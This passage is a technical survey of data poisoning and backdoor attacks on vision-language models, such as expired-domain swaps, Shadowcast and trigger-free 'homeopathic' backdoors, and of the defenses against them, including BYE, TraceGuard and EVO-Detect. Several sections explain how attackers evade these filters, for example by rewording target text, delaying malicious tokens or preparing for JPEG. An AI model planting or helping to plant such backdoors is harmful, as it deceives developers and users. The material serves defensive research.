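When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, the name expires and anyone can buy it, so an attacker doesn't have to break into the site to control its images. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, an attacker could have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

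To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought several expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no images, and they found no sign of an attack in the two datasets they searched. The one suspicious domain in CC3M belonged to a reseller that answered every image request with an advertisement.

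Someone who buys a domain controls the images served from it but not their captions, which stay in the published list. This hardly hinders a clean-label attack, because the attacker could look for captions that already name Biden and serve slightly altered photographs of him at those addresses. The captions would probably stress his name less than Shadowcast's do, so the attack might need more examples. Carlini and colleagues tested a cruder version on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, and a CLIP model trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of their tests.

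A cryptographic hash can prevent the swap. The maintainer publishes a short fingerprint of each image file, and the downloader rejects any file whose fingerprint doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted such hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. But websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which also changes the fingerprint. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched. The check would have rejected about 62% of the images still online.

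A perceptual hash tolerates small changes like those in a Shadowcast poison. No hash helps if the maintainer computed it after the image was poisoned.

These measurements date from 2022 and 2023 and cover collections of web images and faces, not instruction mixtures. A mixture that stores its own image files is safe from later swaps, but it may still contain pictures that its makers, or the makers of one of its sources, downloaded from a list of links.

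### Data that is harmless until someone mixes it

A developer with 200 sources could test each one by tuning a model on it alone and looking for bad behavior. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that such a test can miss a backdoor. In their experiments, some poisoned data had little or no effect alone but created a backdoor once they added clean data.

The researchers' main example uses lists of numbers. They told Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, to answer in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contain no German words. A fresh copy of the model, tuned on these examples alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the tuned model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned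 Michael, and none if it didn't.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. Tuning on the 5,000 poisoned examples for the same number of steps still produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned examples without clean ones gave at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data resolves an ambiguity. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can link German to either. It tends to choose the task, which is the larger part of the prompt, and ordinary questions don't involve that task. The clean examples contain the same task without the German influence, leaving the name as the only explanation. They express this in a simple formula for how much of the hidden behavior appears:

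$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe the model's resistance to linking the behavior to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L\approx0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to about 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

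The results are mostly consistent. The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced the clean number lists. They also disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the examples, so the poisoned data needs some feature that the clean data lacks.

In a large mixture, that feature might come from the source collection. Each collection has its own templates and kinds of images, which similar tasks in other collections may lack. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardizing such marks before combining sources, but they did not test this.

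They also did not test training on images paired with text. They trained their two language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, only on text, although the smaller one, Gemma 3, can also process images. The only experiment with images used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and there the poison was harmful on its own. The researchers put a white patch on the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them 7, and the network learned to classify those digits as 7 when patched, with or without clean data. Adding clean data raised the rate at which it classified other patched digits as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%.

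Clarke and colleagues cite other experiments in which clean data made no difference to a backdoor, weakened it, or restricted it to its trigger. In BadVLMDriver, the attack on driving models, the unaltered road scenes restricted the backdoor to its trigger. Shadowcast has no trigger, so diluting its poisoned data with clean data is more likely to weaken the attack.

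## Filtering out poisoned examples

CLIPScore, VDC and Detect-CLIP missed at least half of Shadowcast's poisons. Two other filters use more evidence than these. BYE (Believe Your Eyes) tunes the model on the suspect data and then examines how the tuned model processes each example. TraceGuard compares each example with the rest of the dataset before tuning.

### BYE: where the model looks

When a language model writes a token, each of its layers gives every earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the new one. In LLaVA-1.5, 576 of the earlier tokens each represent one patch of the image, so their weights form a rough map of the regions that influence the next word.

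For an ordinary photograph, attention usually spreads over the objects that matter for the question. In a model tuned on patched images, Rong and colleagues found that the trigger draws attention away from the rest of the picture in some layers. They call this attention collapse, and BYE uses it to find the poisons:

1. Tune the model on the whole suspect dataset, including any poisons.
2. Run the tuned model on every training example. In each layer, record the attention from the first answer token to the image tokens.
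3. Compute the entropy of that attention, which is high when it is spread out and low when it is concentrated.
4. Fit two bell curves to the entropies in each layer, and keep only the layers where the curves are far apart.
5. Average each example's entropy over those layers, divide the examples into two groups, and remove the group with low entropy.
6. Tune the model again on what is left.

If $a_t$ is the share of attention on image token $t$, the entropy is

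$$H=-\sum_{t=1}^{576}a_t\ln a_t.$$

When all 576 tokens get equal attention, $H=\ln 576\approx6.36$. Rong and colleagues used a small black square in the middle of the image as their trigger. In a square image it covers parts of four tokens. If those four share 90% of the attention equally and the other 572 share the rest, then

$$H=-0.9\ln 0.225-0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{572}\approx2.21.$$

BYE keeps a layer if the distance between the centers of the two curves divided by their combined spread, $|\mu_1-\mu_2|/\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$, is at least 2. For example, if the centers are at 5.5 and 3.0 and each curve has a standard deviation of 0.8, the result is 2.2 and the layer qualifies. In one test, a threshold of 3 left no layers, and when every layer was used, more than half of the removed examples were clean.

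Rong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data for four tasks: science questions, puzzles about diagrams, photo captions and questions about satellite images. Every poisoned example had the response "Backdoor Attack!".

| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5-7B: poison recall | Attack success | InternVL2.5-8B: poison recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 94.7% | 97.3% → 0.1% | 97.9% | 97.1% → 9.0% |
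| IconQA | 86.4% | 87.9% → 0.0% | 91.0% | 92.1% → 6.9% |
| Flickr30k | 80.3% | 82.8% → 1.4% | 82.0% | 76.6% → 12.4% |
| RSVQA | 99.4% | 99.9% → 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% → 7.2% |

BYE removed less than 1% of the clean examples in every case, and performance on ordinary inputs fell by at most about 2 points. Discarding a random 20% of the data hardly weakened the attack.

On Flickr30k, roughly 200 of the 1,000 poisons got past the filter, yet LLaVA almost never gave the attacker's response. In *BackdoorVLM*, 200 patched examples also failed to plant a refusal in LLaVA. BYE may have succeeded here partly because a plain patch is a weak trigger. A trigger that needs only 20 poisons could still work after BYE removed the same share of the poisons.

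InternVL's result on satellite images is harder to explain, because the attack still succeeded 7.2% of the time with only about 2 of 1,000 poisons remaining. Part of the backdoor may have survived from the first round of tuning, if the second round continued from the poisoned model instead of the original one.

Rong and colleagues also tried a checkerboard patch, patches in random positions and several patches at once. With several patches, recall fell to 88.6% and about a fifth of the removed examples were clean, but the attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time. All of these triggers still occupy small, distinct parts of the image.

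### Poisons without a patch

BYE works much less well when the trigger covers the whole picture. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) explains why with an idealized calculation. If the trigger is a patch, the model can put all its attention on the few tokens that contain it, so the entropy of its attention can't exceed the logarithm of their number, which is 1.39 for four tokens. If the trigger is blended into the whole picture, the model may need evidence from all 576 tokens, which raises the limit to 6.36, the same as for a clean image.

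Liu and colleagues' own filter, TCAP, measures how the first answer token divides its attention between the fixed system instructions, the image and the user's question. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute attention separately. They found that triggers disrupt this division in a few heads, mostly in deeper layers. TCAP selects the heads whose attention to the system instructions separates the examples into distinct groups, then combines those heads' votes on whether each example is poisoned.

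The table shows poison recall for InternVL2.5-8B on ScienceQA, with 10% of the data poisoned.

| Trigger | BYE | TCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Blended picture | 0.0% | 96.7% |
| Stripes | 11.7% | 85.4% |
| Slight warping of the image | 4.7% | 99.4% |
| Change to some frequencies | 8.4% | 81.0% |

BYE can also fail on a patch when the model is newer. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it found 99.9% of the patched examples, but the reported precision implies that it also removed about 65% of the clean ones. With LLaVA-NeXT-8B, it found only 7.4% of the patched examples.

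On LLaVA-NeXT, the blended trigger reversed BYE's effect. Some blended poisons produced unusually high entropy, so the low-entropy group was mostly clean examples. The published precision and recall imply that BYE discarded over 99% of the clean data and kept 86% of the poisons. The retrained model got none of the ordinary science questions right and gave the attacker's response to every triggered input.

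Shadowcast has no trigger, and the model must attend to the person in the picture to learn the false name, so its attention is unlikely to collapse onto a small region. The tests of BYE did not include Shadowcast, but Shadowcast's poisoned examples would probably fall into the same entropy group as clean portraits.

Shadowcast does seem to affect attention in the model as a whole. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared suspect models with the original developer's clean version on a small set of clean images. Models poisoned with Shadowcast, ImgTrojan or VL-Trojan distributed their attention to the image abnormally, especially in the first layer of the language model. The test identified poisoned models with an average F1 score of 98.5%, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged models that are poisoned. A developer can use the test to detect that the tuning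 data contained poison, but not to find the poisoned examples.

Filters that look for outliers among the image features alone may also miss poisoned examples. Jian and Yang tried three such filters on their preference poisons, and two detected only a small fraction of them.

### TraceGuard: comparing neighbors

TraceGuard starts from the idea that poisons have to reinforce one another. Li and colleagues express this through the gradients, which show how each example would change the model's weights. For one linear layer, the similarity between the gradients of examples $i$ and $j$ is

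$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss at its output. Two poisons push the weights in the same direction if their inputs are similar and both call for the same change in the output. A group of effective poisons should therefore leave a pattern across the dataset, such as a shared phrase or an odd relation between images and texts. The argument doesn't guarantee that a filter can see the pattern.

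To look for it, TraceGuard computes features for every image and text with a public CLIP model, without running the VLM. It then finds the ten nearest neighbors of each image among the other images, and of each text among the other texts. One of its measures, neighbor support, is the average similarity between an example's text and the texts of its image neighbors:

$$\text{support}(i)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\in N(i)}t_i^\top t_j.$$

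Here $t_i$ is the feature vector of example $i$'s text, scaled to length 1, and $N(i)$ is the set of the example's ten nearest neighbors by image.

A Shadowcast poison might have a caption about Biden and image features like Trump's. Suppose eight of its ten nearest image neighbors are real photographs of Trump, whose captions have a similarity of 0.5 to the poison's caption, and the other two are poisons, whose captions have a similarity of 0.9. The poison's support is the average of these similarities, $(8\times0.5+2\times0.9)/10=0.58$. A clean photograph might have a support of 0.8, so a filter could flag the poison by its lower support.

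But if the dataset contains few photographs of Trump, most of a poisoned example's neighbors may be other poisons. With eight poisons and two real photographs, the support rises to 0.82 and the example looks normal. TraceGuard also uses a smaller CLIP model than LLaVA-1.5 does, and a poison made for one encoder may not resemble Trump as closely to another.

Neighbor disagreement captures the mismatch in a different way. Starting from an example, TraceGuard moves to its image neighbors and then to their text neighbors. It also takes the two steps in the opposite order and compares where the routes end:

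$$D(i)=\|(P_xP_y-P_yP_x)_{i,:}\|_2.$$

Each row of $P_x$ contains an example's weights on its image neighbors, and each row of $P_y$ contains its weights on its text neighbors. If each step uses only one neighbor, $D$ is 0 when both routes end at the same example and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ when they don't. For a clean picture of a soccer match, both routes might end at the same picture of another match. For the Biden poison, the image-first route could go to a photograph of Trump and then to another caption about Trump, while the text-first route starts with another caption about Biden.

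The table lists all six features. The last column gives the share of Shadowcast poisons above a threshold that 5% of clean examples also exceed, so a feature that doesn't distinguish poisons from clean examples would score about 5%.

| Feature | What makes an example suspicious | Shadowcast poisons found |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | Similar images have different texts | 17% |
| Text-to-image support | Similar texts have different images | 6% |
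| Neighbor disagreement | The two routes end at different examples | 90% |
| Support gap | Neighbors are alike in one form but not in the other | 70% |
| Phrase frequency | Many other examples contain one of its phrases | 2% |
| Phrase erasure gain | Deleting a phrase makes the text fit its image neighbors better | 72% |

Dozens of Shadowcast captions repeat the same name, but the phrase frequency feature uses the most common phrase in each text. Ordinary image descriptions probably share stock wording that is more common than the name, which would explain the 2% for this feature.

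### Choosing how much to remove

A feature that exposes one attack may miss another, and the defender doesn't know which attack was used. TraceGuard therefore combines the features into five rankings of the dataset and computes $a_i$, the number of rankings that place example $i$ in their top 10%.

TraceGuard takes the ranking whose leading examples also rank highly in the others, and decides how far down the list to cut. It tries fixed fractions $p$ from 1% to 70%. For each one, it subtracts the average $a_i$ below the cut from the average above it to get a contrast $c$. It then picks the fraction with the highest value of

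$$p\,(c-2),$$

provided that $c$ is at least 1. Suppose the top 5% of examples have an average count of 3.5 and the others 0.34. The contrast is 3.16, and the score is $0.05\times1.16=0.058$. If a cut at 10% gives averages of 2.4 and 0.29, the score is only 0.011, so TraceGuard chooses 5%.

TraceGuard then checks whether a different set would be better. If many of the suspicious examples share a phrase that is rare elsewhere, it considers removing every example that contains the phrase. If there is no such phrase, it looks for a sharp drop in the feature values near the top of a ranking. On the Shadowcast variant MP-Nav, this step raised recall from 5% to 100%, and TraceGuard removed 4.4% of clean examples instead of 20.1%.

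### Results over 19 attacks

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attack configurations. Nine poison the tuning of VLMs that generate text, and the others poison CLIP-style training, image retrieval or image encoders. On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. After training on the filtered data, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 configurations.

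For Shadowcast, it removed every poison along with 7.4% of the clean data, and the attack's success rate dropped to 0.17%.

The model's accuracy on clean inputs also fell, from 90.2% to 72.0%. The loss of clean training data doesn't explain this drop, because accuracy was 69.5% when the researchers removed only the poisons and kept every clean example. The model may also have been learning to recognize the destination concept from the accurately captioned poisons.

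TraceGuard is fairly practical to run. Its two measured stages together took about half an hour to an hour for 100,000 examples, and three to four hours for nearly 600,000. BYE requires two rounds of tuning.

### Where TraceGuard fails

**High recall can leave an attack intact.** TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisons from ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on CLIP training, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control, removing all the poisons reduced the rate to 1.6%, so the few that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack. TraceGuard also removed 90% of the poisons from another attack, CBV, whose success rate rose from 4.4% to 6.8%. The CBV result is weak evidence about protection because the attack hardly worked in this test even before filtering, whereas its inventors reported success rates of 84–88%.

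**TraceGuard misses poison at some rates.** Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison from BadCLIP++, another attack on CLIP training. TraceGuard missed all of it at all four tested rates between 0% and 5%, although it discarded 10% of the data each time. Yet in the main experiment, it found all of this attack's poisons at a rate that works out to about 0.3%. The rate tests used resampled datasets, so detection seems to depend heavily on which clean examples surround the poisons. For a backdoor triggered by an everyday concept in the image, recall fell from 100% to 3.4% when the poisoned share of the data rose from 10% to 20%.

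**TraceGuard also removes clean data.** When no cut-off gives enough contrast, it still starts from the top 1% of a ranking, so it can't conclude that a dataset is clean. It removed 5–10% of the examples in poison-free datasets from a single source and 20% of those in a mixture of four sources. It removed 41.4% of the web images from CC3M but only 5.7% of one set of everyday photographs from COCO. At 20%, a developer would lose about 133,000 of LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 tuning examples, and unusual kinds of images could disappear almost completely.

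**Rewording the target text can hide poisons from the filter.** Li and colleagues rewrote the attacker's target text in several ways and divided the versions among the poisons. In an attack on image retrieval, using two wordings lowered the filter's recall from 100% to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Rewording didn't help MP-Nav, where recall stayed at 100%. Changing MP-Nav's images to evade the filter lowered recall to 75%, but the attack then succeeded only 3.9% of the time, even without any defense. The MP-Nav results support the idea that an attack needs some suspicious patterns to work, though the retrieval attack is a counterexample.

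TraceGuard's results on Shadowcast and MP-Nav changed completely when the researchers replaced the CLIP encoder that computes its features and kept everything else the same. Each cell gives poison recall and the share of clean examples removed.

| Encoder | Shadowcast | MP-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% / 7.4% | 100% / 4.5% |
| CLIP RN50 | 2% / 5.1% | 0% / 5.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% / 11.3% | 0% / 11.3% |
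| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% / 49.9% | 100% / 53.3% |
| SigLIP Base | 100% / 7.4% | 0% / 9.7% |

This may be the most serious weakness for anyone worried about clean-label poisons. A developer can't tell from the filter's output which encoder exposes an unknown attack. Running several encoders and removing every example that any of them flags would also discard a large part of the clean data.

**Filtering can miss some attacks when a dataset contains several.** TraceGuard removes one final set of examples, which may not cover every pattern. In a dataset that contained both BadCLIP++ and a patch backdoor, it found all the BadCLIP++ poisons but only 4.7% of the patched examples. With two more attacks added, it found at least 90% of the patched examples but almost none of the BadCLIP++ poisons.

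### EVO-Detect: the first five tokens of the answer

BYE and TCAP measure attention only when the model starts its answer. *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) introduced EVO-Detect, which follows the first five tokens. Like BYE, it uses a model already trained on the suspect data, but it records two kinds of signal at each step.

The attention flow covers the share of attention that goes to the image, the entropy of the attention, and how much its pattern changes from one token to the next. The logits flow shows how much the model's prediction depends on the image and on the text. EVO-Detect computes the probabilities for the next token three times: with the full input, with only the text and with only the image. It then compares them:

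$$\ell_t^{\text{txt}}=\mathrm{JS}(p_t^{\text{full}},p_t^{\text{txt}}),\qquad \ell_t^{\text{img}}=\mathrm{JS}(p_t^{\text{full}},p_t^{\text{img}}),\qquad g_t=\ell_t^{\text{img}}-\ell_t^{\text{txt}}.$$

$\mathrm{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If a phrase in the question triggers a fixed refusal, removing the image barely changes the prediction, so $\ell_t^{\text{txt}}$ might be 0.05. Removing the question also removes the trigger, so $\ell_t^{\text{img}}$ might be 0.75. The gap $g_t$ is then 0.70. For an ordinary question about a picture, both distances might be close to 0.5, with a gap near zero.

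EVO-Detect needs clean data to judge whether a gap is abnormal. It compares each example with the typical pattern in 64 trusted examples, then discounts deviations that also occur in harmless control examples, such as slightly noisy images. Without this correction, the average F1 score in one test dropped from 88.9% to 68.2%.

Huang and colleagues tested six types of backdoor with Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5 on four datasets. The table gives the average attack success rate after each filter removed the examples it flagged and the model was tuned again.

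| Filter | Image triggers | Text triggers | Both needed together | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| BYE | 69.7% | 83.4% | 81.3% | 76.2% |
| TCAP | 36.0% | 43.4% | 71.8% | 44.4% |
| EVO-Detect | 2.2% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 3.3% |

EVO-Detect hardly affected ordinary performance, with an average score of 74.4 compared with 74.9 without a filter. Its advantage depends on examining tokens beyond the first. In one experiment, text-triggered attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time when it used one step and 16.0% when it used five.

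The older filters did much worse in these tests than in their original ones. For a patch backdoor in InternVL2.5 on ScienceQA, Rong and colleagues reported 9.0% attack success after BYE, while Huang and colleagues measured 83.5%. For a blended trigger in Qwen3-VL on the same dataset, attack success after TCAP was 15.6% in the original tests and 56.7% in Huang and colleagues' tests. Differences in the triggers and tuning could explain some of these gaps, so the size of EVO-Detect's lead is less certain than it appears in the table.

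An attacker who knows that the filter reads five tokens can begin the malicious text later. With the malicious text delayed by seven tokens, a backdoor that needed both a text and an image trigger succeeded 43.3% of the time after filtering. Extending the window to 12 tokens reduced this to 3.3%, but the attacker could delay the text further.

The clean examples are another weak point, because a developer can't safely draw them from a suspect dataset. Results for patches and text triggers stayed stable when up to 5% of the reference examples were poisoned, but worsened substantially at 10%. The control examples also depend on whether the filter is meant to detect image or text triggers, so a developer who doesn't know which to expect might have to run more than one audit.

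Processing each example takes about four seconds, roughly twice as long as with BYE or TCAP. At that speed, 10,000 customer examples would take about 11 hours, and LLaVA-1.5's full tuning set would take a month if processed one example at a time.

All six backdoors in these tests had a trigger. EVO-Detect would probably work poorly against Shadowcast, which has none, because the model's answer about a poisoned photograph depends on both the image and the question. Removing either would change the prediction much as it does for a clean photograph.

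## Cleaning the images and repairing the tuned model

A developer who can't tell which images carry a hidden perturbation can purify all of them. Unlike filtering, purification keeps every example and changes its pixels. The change has to be large enough to destroy the perturbation but small enough that the picture still fits its text. If some poison gets through, the developer can train in a way that resists it or try to repair the tuned model.

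### How processing disturbs a perturbation

Feature collision tunes each pixel change to its exact position on the encoder's grid, and random resizing and cropping shift those positions. If a crop moves the picture by five pixels, every change lands in a different place within the grid's 14-by-14-pixel squares. Resizing also averages neighboring pixels, so changes that alternate between +8 and −8 mostly cancel out.

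JPEG compression can round the perturbation away. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. Lower quality settings use larger steps. Suppose a pattern has strength 42 and the step is 10. JPEG then stores 40. A perturbation that raises the strength to 44 disappears, because 44 also rounds to 40. But if it raises the strength to 46, JPEG stores 50, and the rounding has made the change larger.

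Lin and colleagues estimated how many of these values in each altered image would round back to their clean versions. The estimate correlated only weakly with how well JPEG protected a model (0.19 on one task and 0.26 on another, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so rounding explains only part of the effect.

Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. For an image $x$ with perturbation $\delta$, the noisy version is

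$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{a}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-a}\;n,$$

where $n$ is random noise and a smaller $a$ means more of it. The noise alone may not be enough, since random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out in the features. The denoising probably matters more, because the diffusion model redraws fine detail to look like that of ordinary photographs, which don't contain the attacker's pattern. With more noise, the model has to redraw more of the picture. This removes more of the perturbation, but it can also alter a face or make small print unreadable.

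None of these methods helps when the trigger is a visible object or a phrase. A purifier is supposed to preserve visible content, so it leaves an object such as a red mug intact, and it doesn't process the instruction that contains a trigger phrase. It also leaves the false text of a dirty-label poison unchanged. It is less clear whether purification stops a square of noise. It may smear the square, but if the developer processes images the same way during tuning and at use, the smeared square could still be consistent enough for the model to learn.

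### Shadowcast after cropping and compression

Random changes to training images had weakened poisoning attacks on image classifiers, so Xu and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5 with random resizing and cropping. The Shadowcast attack stayed effective on all four of its tasks, even though the attacker hadn't planned for these changes. The attack became stronger when the attacker applied the same random changes while crafting the poisons.

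Xu and colleagues also compressed every training image as a JPEG before tuning, and the attack remained effective on three of the four tasks. Planning for JPEG is harder than planning for crops, because the attacker's search needs gradients and rounding doesn't provide useful ones, since a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. They therefore used a smooth approximation of JPEG while crafting the images, which raised the success rate in most cases.

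Developers who resize, crop or compress images during normal data preparation therefore shouldn't count on those steps to stop Shadowcast. Xu and colleagues did not test diffusion purification or any defense designed against poisoning.

### Protected photographs as a test case

The closest evidence on diffusion purification comes from an experiment by Miao and colleagues, in which people alter their own photographs to protect themselves. A stranger could take personal photographs that someone has posted online, tune a VLM on them with texts that name the person, and publish a model that identifies the person in new pictures. To prevent this, the person alters each photograph by at most 8/255 before posting it. The alteration pushes the image's features, measured after the connector, towards the opposite of their original direction.

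The attack success rate here is the share of new photographs for which the stranger's model reveals the person's identity. A high rate therefore means that the protective poison failed, whereas it usually means that a poison worked. If the rate rises when the stranger purifies the photographs before tuning, the purification worked. The table gives the rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, first for general requests to describe the image and then for questions that probe for private details.

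| Photographs used for tuning | General requests | Probing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Protected | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| Protected, then JPEG at quality 75 | 16.5% | 19.3% |
| Protected, then JPEG at quality 50 | 24.4% | 27.6% |
| Protected, then diffusion with 100 steps | 28.2% | 31.4% |
| Protected, then diffusion with 250 steps | 22.3% | 26.8% |
| Protected, then a strong blur | 32.4% | 38.6% |

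Diffusion with 100 steps weakened the protection more than JPEG did, but only by about 4 percentage points compared with the stronger JPEG setting. Running it for 250 steps worked less well, and Miao and colleagues suggest that heavier purification also distorts the details that identify a person. Blurring appears to work best, but after heavy blurring the tuned model tended to repeat what it had memorized regardless of the picture, so some of its correct answers probably didn't come from recognizing anyone.

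Even diffusion with 100 steps recovered only about 28% of the difference between protected and unprotected photographs. Leaving one photograph in five unprotected helped the stranger much more, raising the rate for general requests to 50.7%.

Purification might work better against Shadowcast because its default poisons are not crafted to survive changes to the image. Miao and colleagues crafted their perturbations to survive random blurring, noise, resizing, cropping and covered areas. Their experiment mainly shows that an image can look clean after purification and still keep much of the perturbation's effect on tuning.

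### The price of cleaning every image

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of purification on a large collection. Their attack targets systems in which a VLM looks up image–text pairs in a database before answering. It adds five false pairs to the database for each question the attacker wants to control, and doesn't involve training.

In the clean-label version, an image generator draws a picture that fits the false text. The attacker then changes the picture's pixel values by up to 32/255 so that the system finds it when a user asks the question. The dirty-label version attaches the false text to the user's own photograph.

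Liu and colleagues purified all 335,135 images in one database, along with the attacker's images. Their method first applies a linear transformation to remove the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to restore the content. Against the clean-label attack, this cut the share of false pairs among the search results by 65 percentage points and the share of questions that got the attacker's answer by 66 points. The dirty-label attack has no perturbation to remove, and, as expected, its share of questions that got the attacker's answer fell by only 4 points.

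Without any attack, accuracy dropped from 82% to 70%. That is six fewer correct answers on a test of only 50 questions, so the true drop could be noticeably smaller or larger.

The purification took about 23 hours on four 80 GB A100 GPUs, or roughly one GPU-second per image. At that speed, purifying the roughly 625,000 examples with images in LLaVA-1.5's tuning data would take about 170 GPU-hours. Training the model takes about 190, so purifying the data would nearly double the computing time.

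Pictures that contain text are especially easy to damage. Diffusion purifiers often shrink an image to 256 by 256 pixels, the size their diffusion model was built for. Lin and colleagues found that one such purifier lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 percentage points. When they ran it on overlapping tiles at full resolution and took a vote over the model's answers for 20 purified copies, accuracy fell by only 4 points.

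Purification can also create mismatches between the images and responses in tuning data. If it makes the prices on a receipt unreadable but the response still quotes them, tuning will teach the model to state prices it can't see. A developer would have to check for this separately, since the text would still be correct.

### When the attacker expects the cleaning

A defense that works against an unprepared attacker may fail once the attacker includes it in the search for an attack. The best measurements come from inference-time attacks. Seip and Hein's altered product photograph made a Qwen3-VL agent choose the attacker's product 93.3% of the time. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered this to 21.6%, about the rate expected from a random choice among five products. When Seip and Hein included an approximation of JPEG in their search, the rate rose to 53.3%. On three other models, the same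 preparation raised the success rate under JPEG from 19–28% to 32–45%.

Robot models show the same pattern. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a visible patch that disrupts models that generate movements by flow matching. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced the patch's success rate to 2%, and preparing the patch for JPEG raised it to 28.7%. In both cases, the attack was still weaker with compression than without a defense.

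Diffusion purification works better, but it also becomes less effective. Lin and colleagues tested it on 60 shopping pages, with one product photograph visibly altered by up to 64/255. The table shows how often the agent chose the right product.

| Defense | Attacker doesn't know the defense | Attacker prepares for it | Accuracy lost on clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 3.0 points |
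| Diffusion | 87.5% | 57.5% | 3.0 points |
| Diffusion with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% | 5.3 points |

The attacker's search has to work through the diffusion model and fresh random noise at each step, so a better attack could lower the middle column further. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the diffusion figures as upper limits.

Some attacks survive simple image cleaning without being designed to. Han and colleagues' attack on web agents still succeeded more than 75% of the time after JPEG compression, blurring or moderate noise. Stronger noise reduced this to 45.7%, but also lowered the agent's accuracy on unaltered pages to 58.5%.

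A poisoner must finish the images before training, usually without knowing which cleaning method, if any, the developer will apply. This favors developers who keep their method secret or vary it between images. The attacker can design a perturbation to survive a range of changes, as Miao and colleagues did, but within the same size limit it may be weaker against each one.

### Changing the training

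Some defenses leave the images in place and make it harder for the model to learn from the poison. One is RobustIT, from *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2025). It trains only small added modules and the vectors that represent words, and it adds two restrictions. The first varies the images and texts during training so that the trigger's appearance keeps changing. The second weakens parts of the added modules that respond unusually strongly to certain inputs, since a backdoor needs a strong response to its trigger. The developer doesn't have to know the trigger. Xun and colleagues report near-zero success rates for seven attacks on captioning.

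Those restrictions can also suppress legitimate learning. In Li and colleagues' comparison of defenses, RobustIT nearly eliminated MP-Nav, the version of Shadowcast with carefully chosen concepts and images, lowering its success rate by 94 percentage points. But performance on clean inputs fell by 37 points. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, since removing only the poisons from Shadowcast's data also lowered accuracy on clean inputs.

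Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, show the model two versions of every training image. One is the original. In the other, a random region covering 1% to 5% of the picture is hidden, replaced with noise or scrambled. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{patch}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{cross}}+\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{entropy}}.$$

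- $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary tuning loss.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{patch}}$ is the squared distance between the model's internal features for the two versions. Keeping it small discourages the model from relying on one small region, such as a trigger.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{cross}}$ is the similarity between the word probabilities for the two versions. Training lowers it, which pushes the two outputs apart.
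- $\mathcal L_{\text{entropy}}$ penalizes the model when it puts almost all the probability on one word.

The cross-view term relies on the assumption that a backdoored answer stays the same when part of the image changes, while an ordinary description varies a little in wording. This assumption is doubtful for short factual answers. When asked the color of a tie, the model should say "green" with the same confidence even if someone hides a corner of the background, but the term penalizes that consistency.

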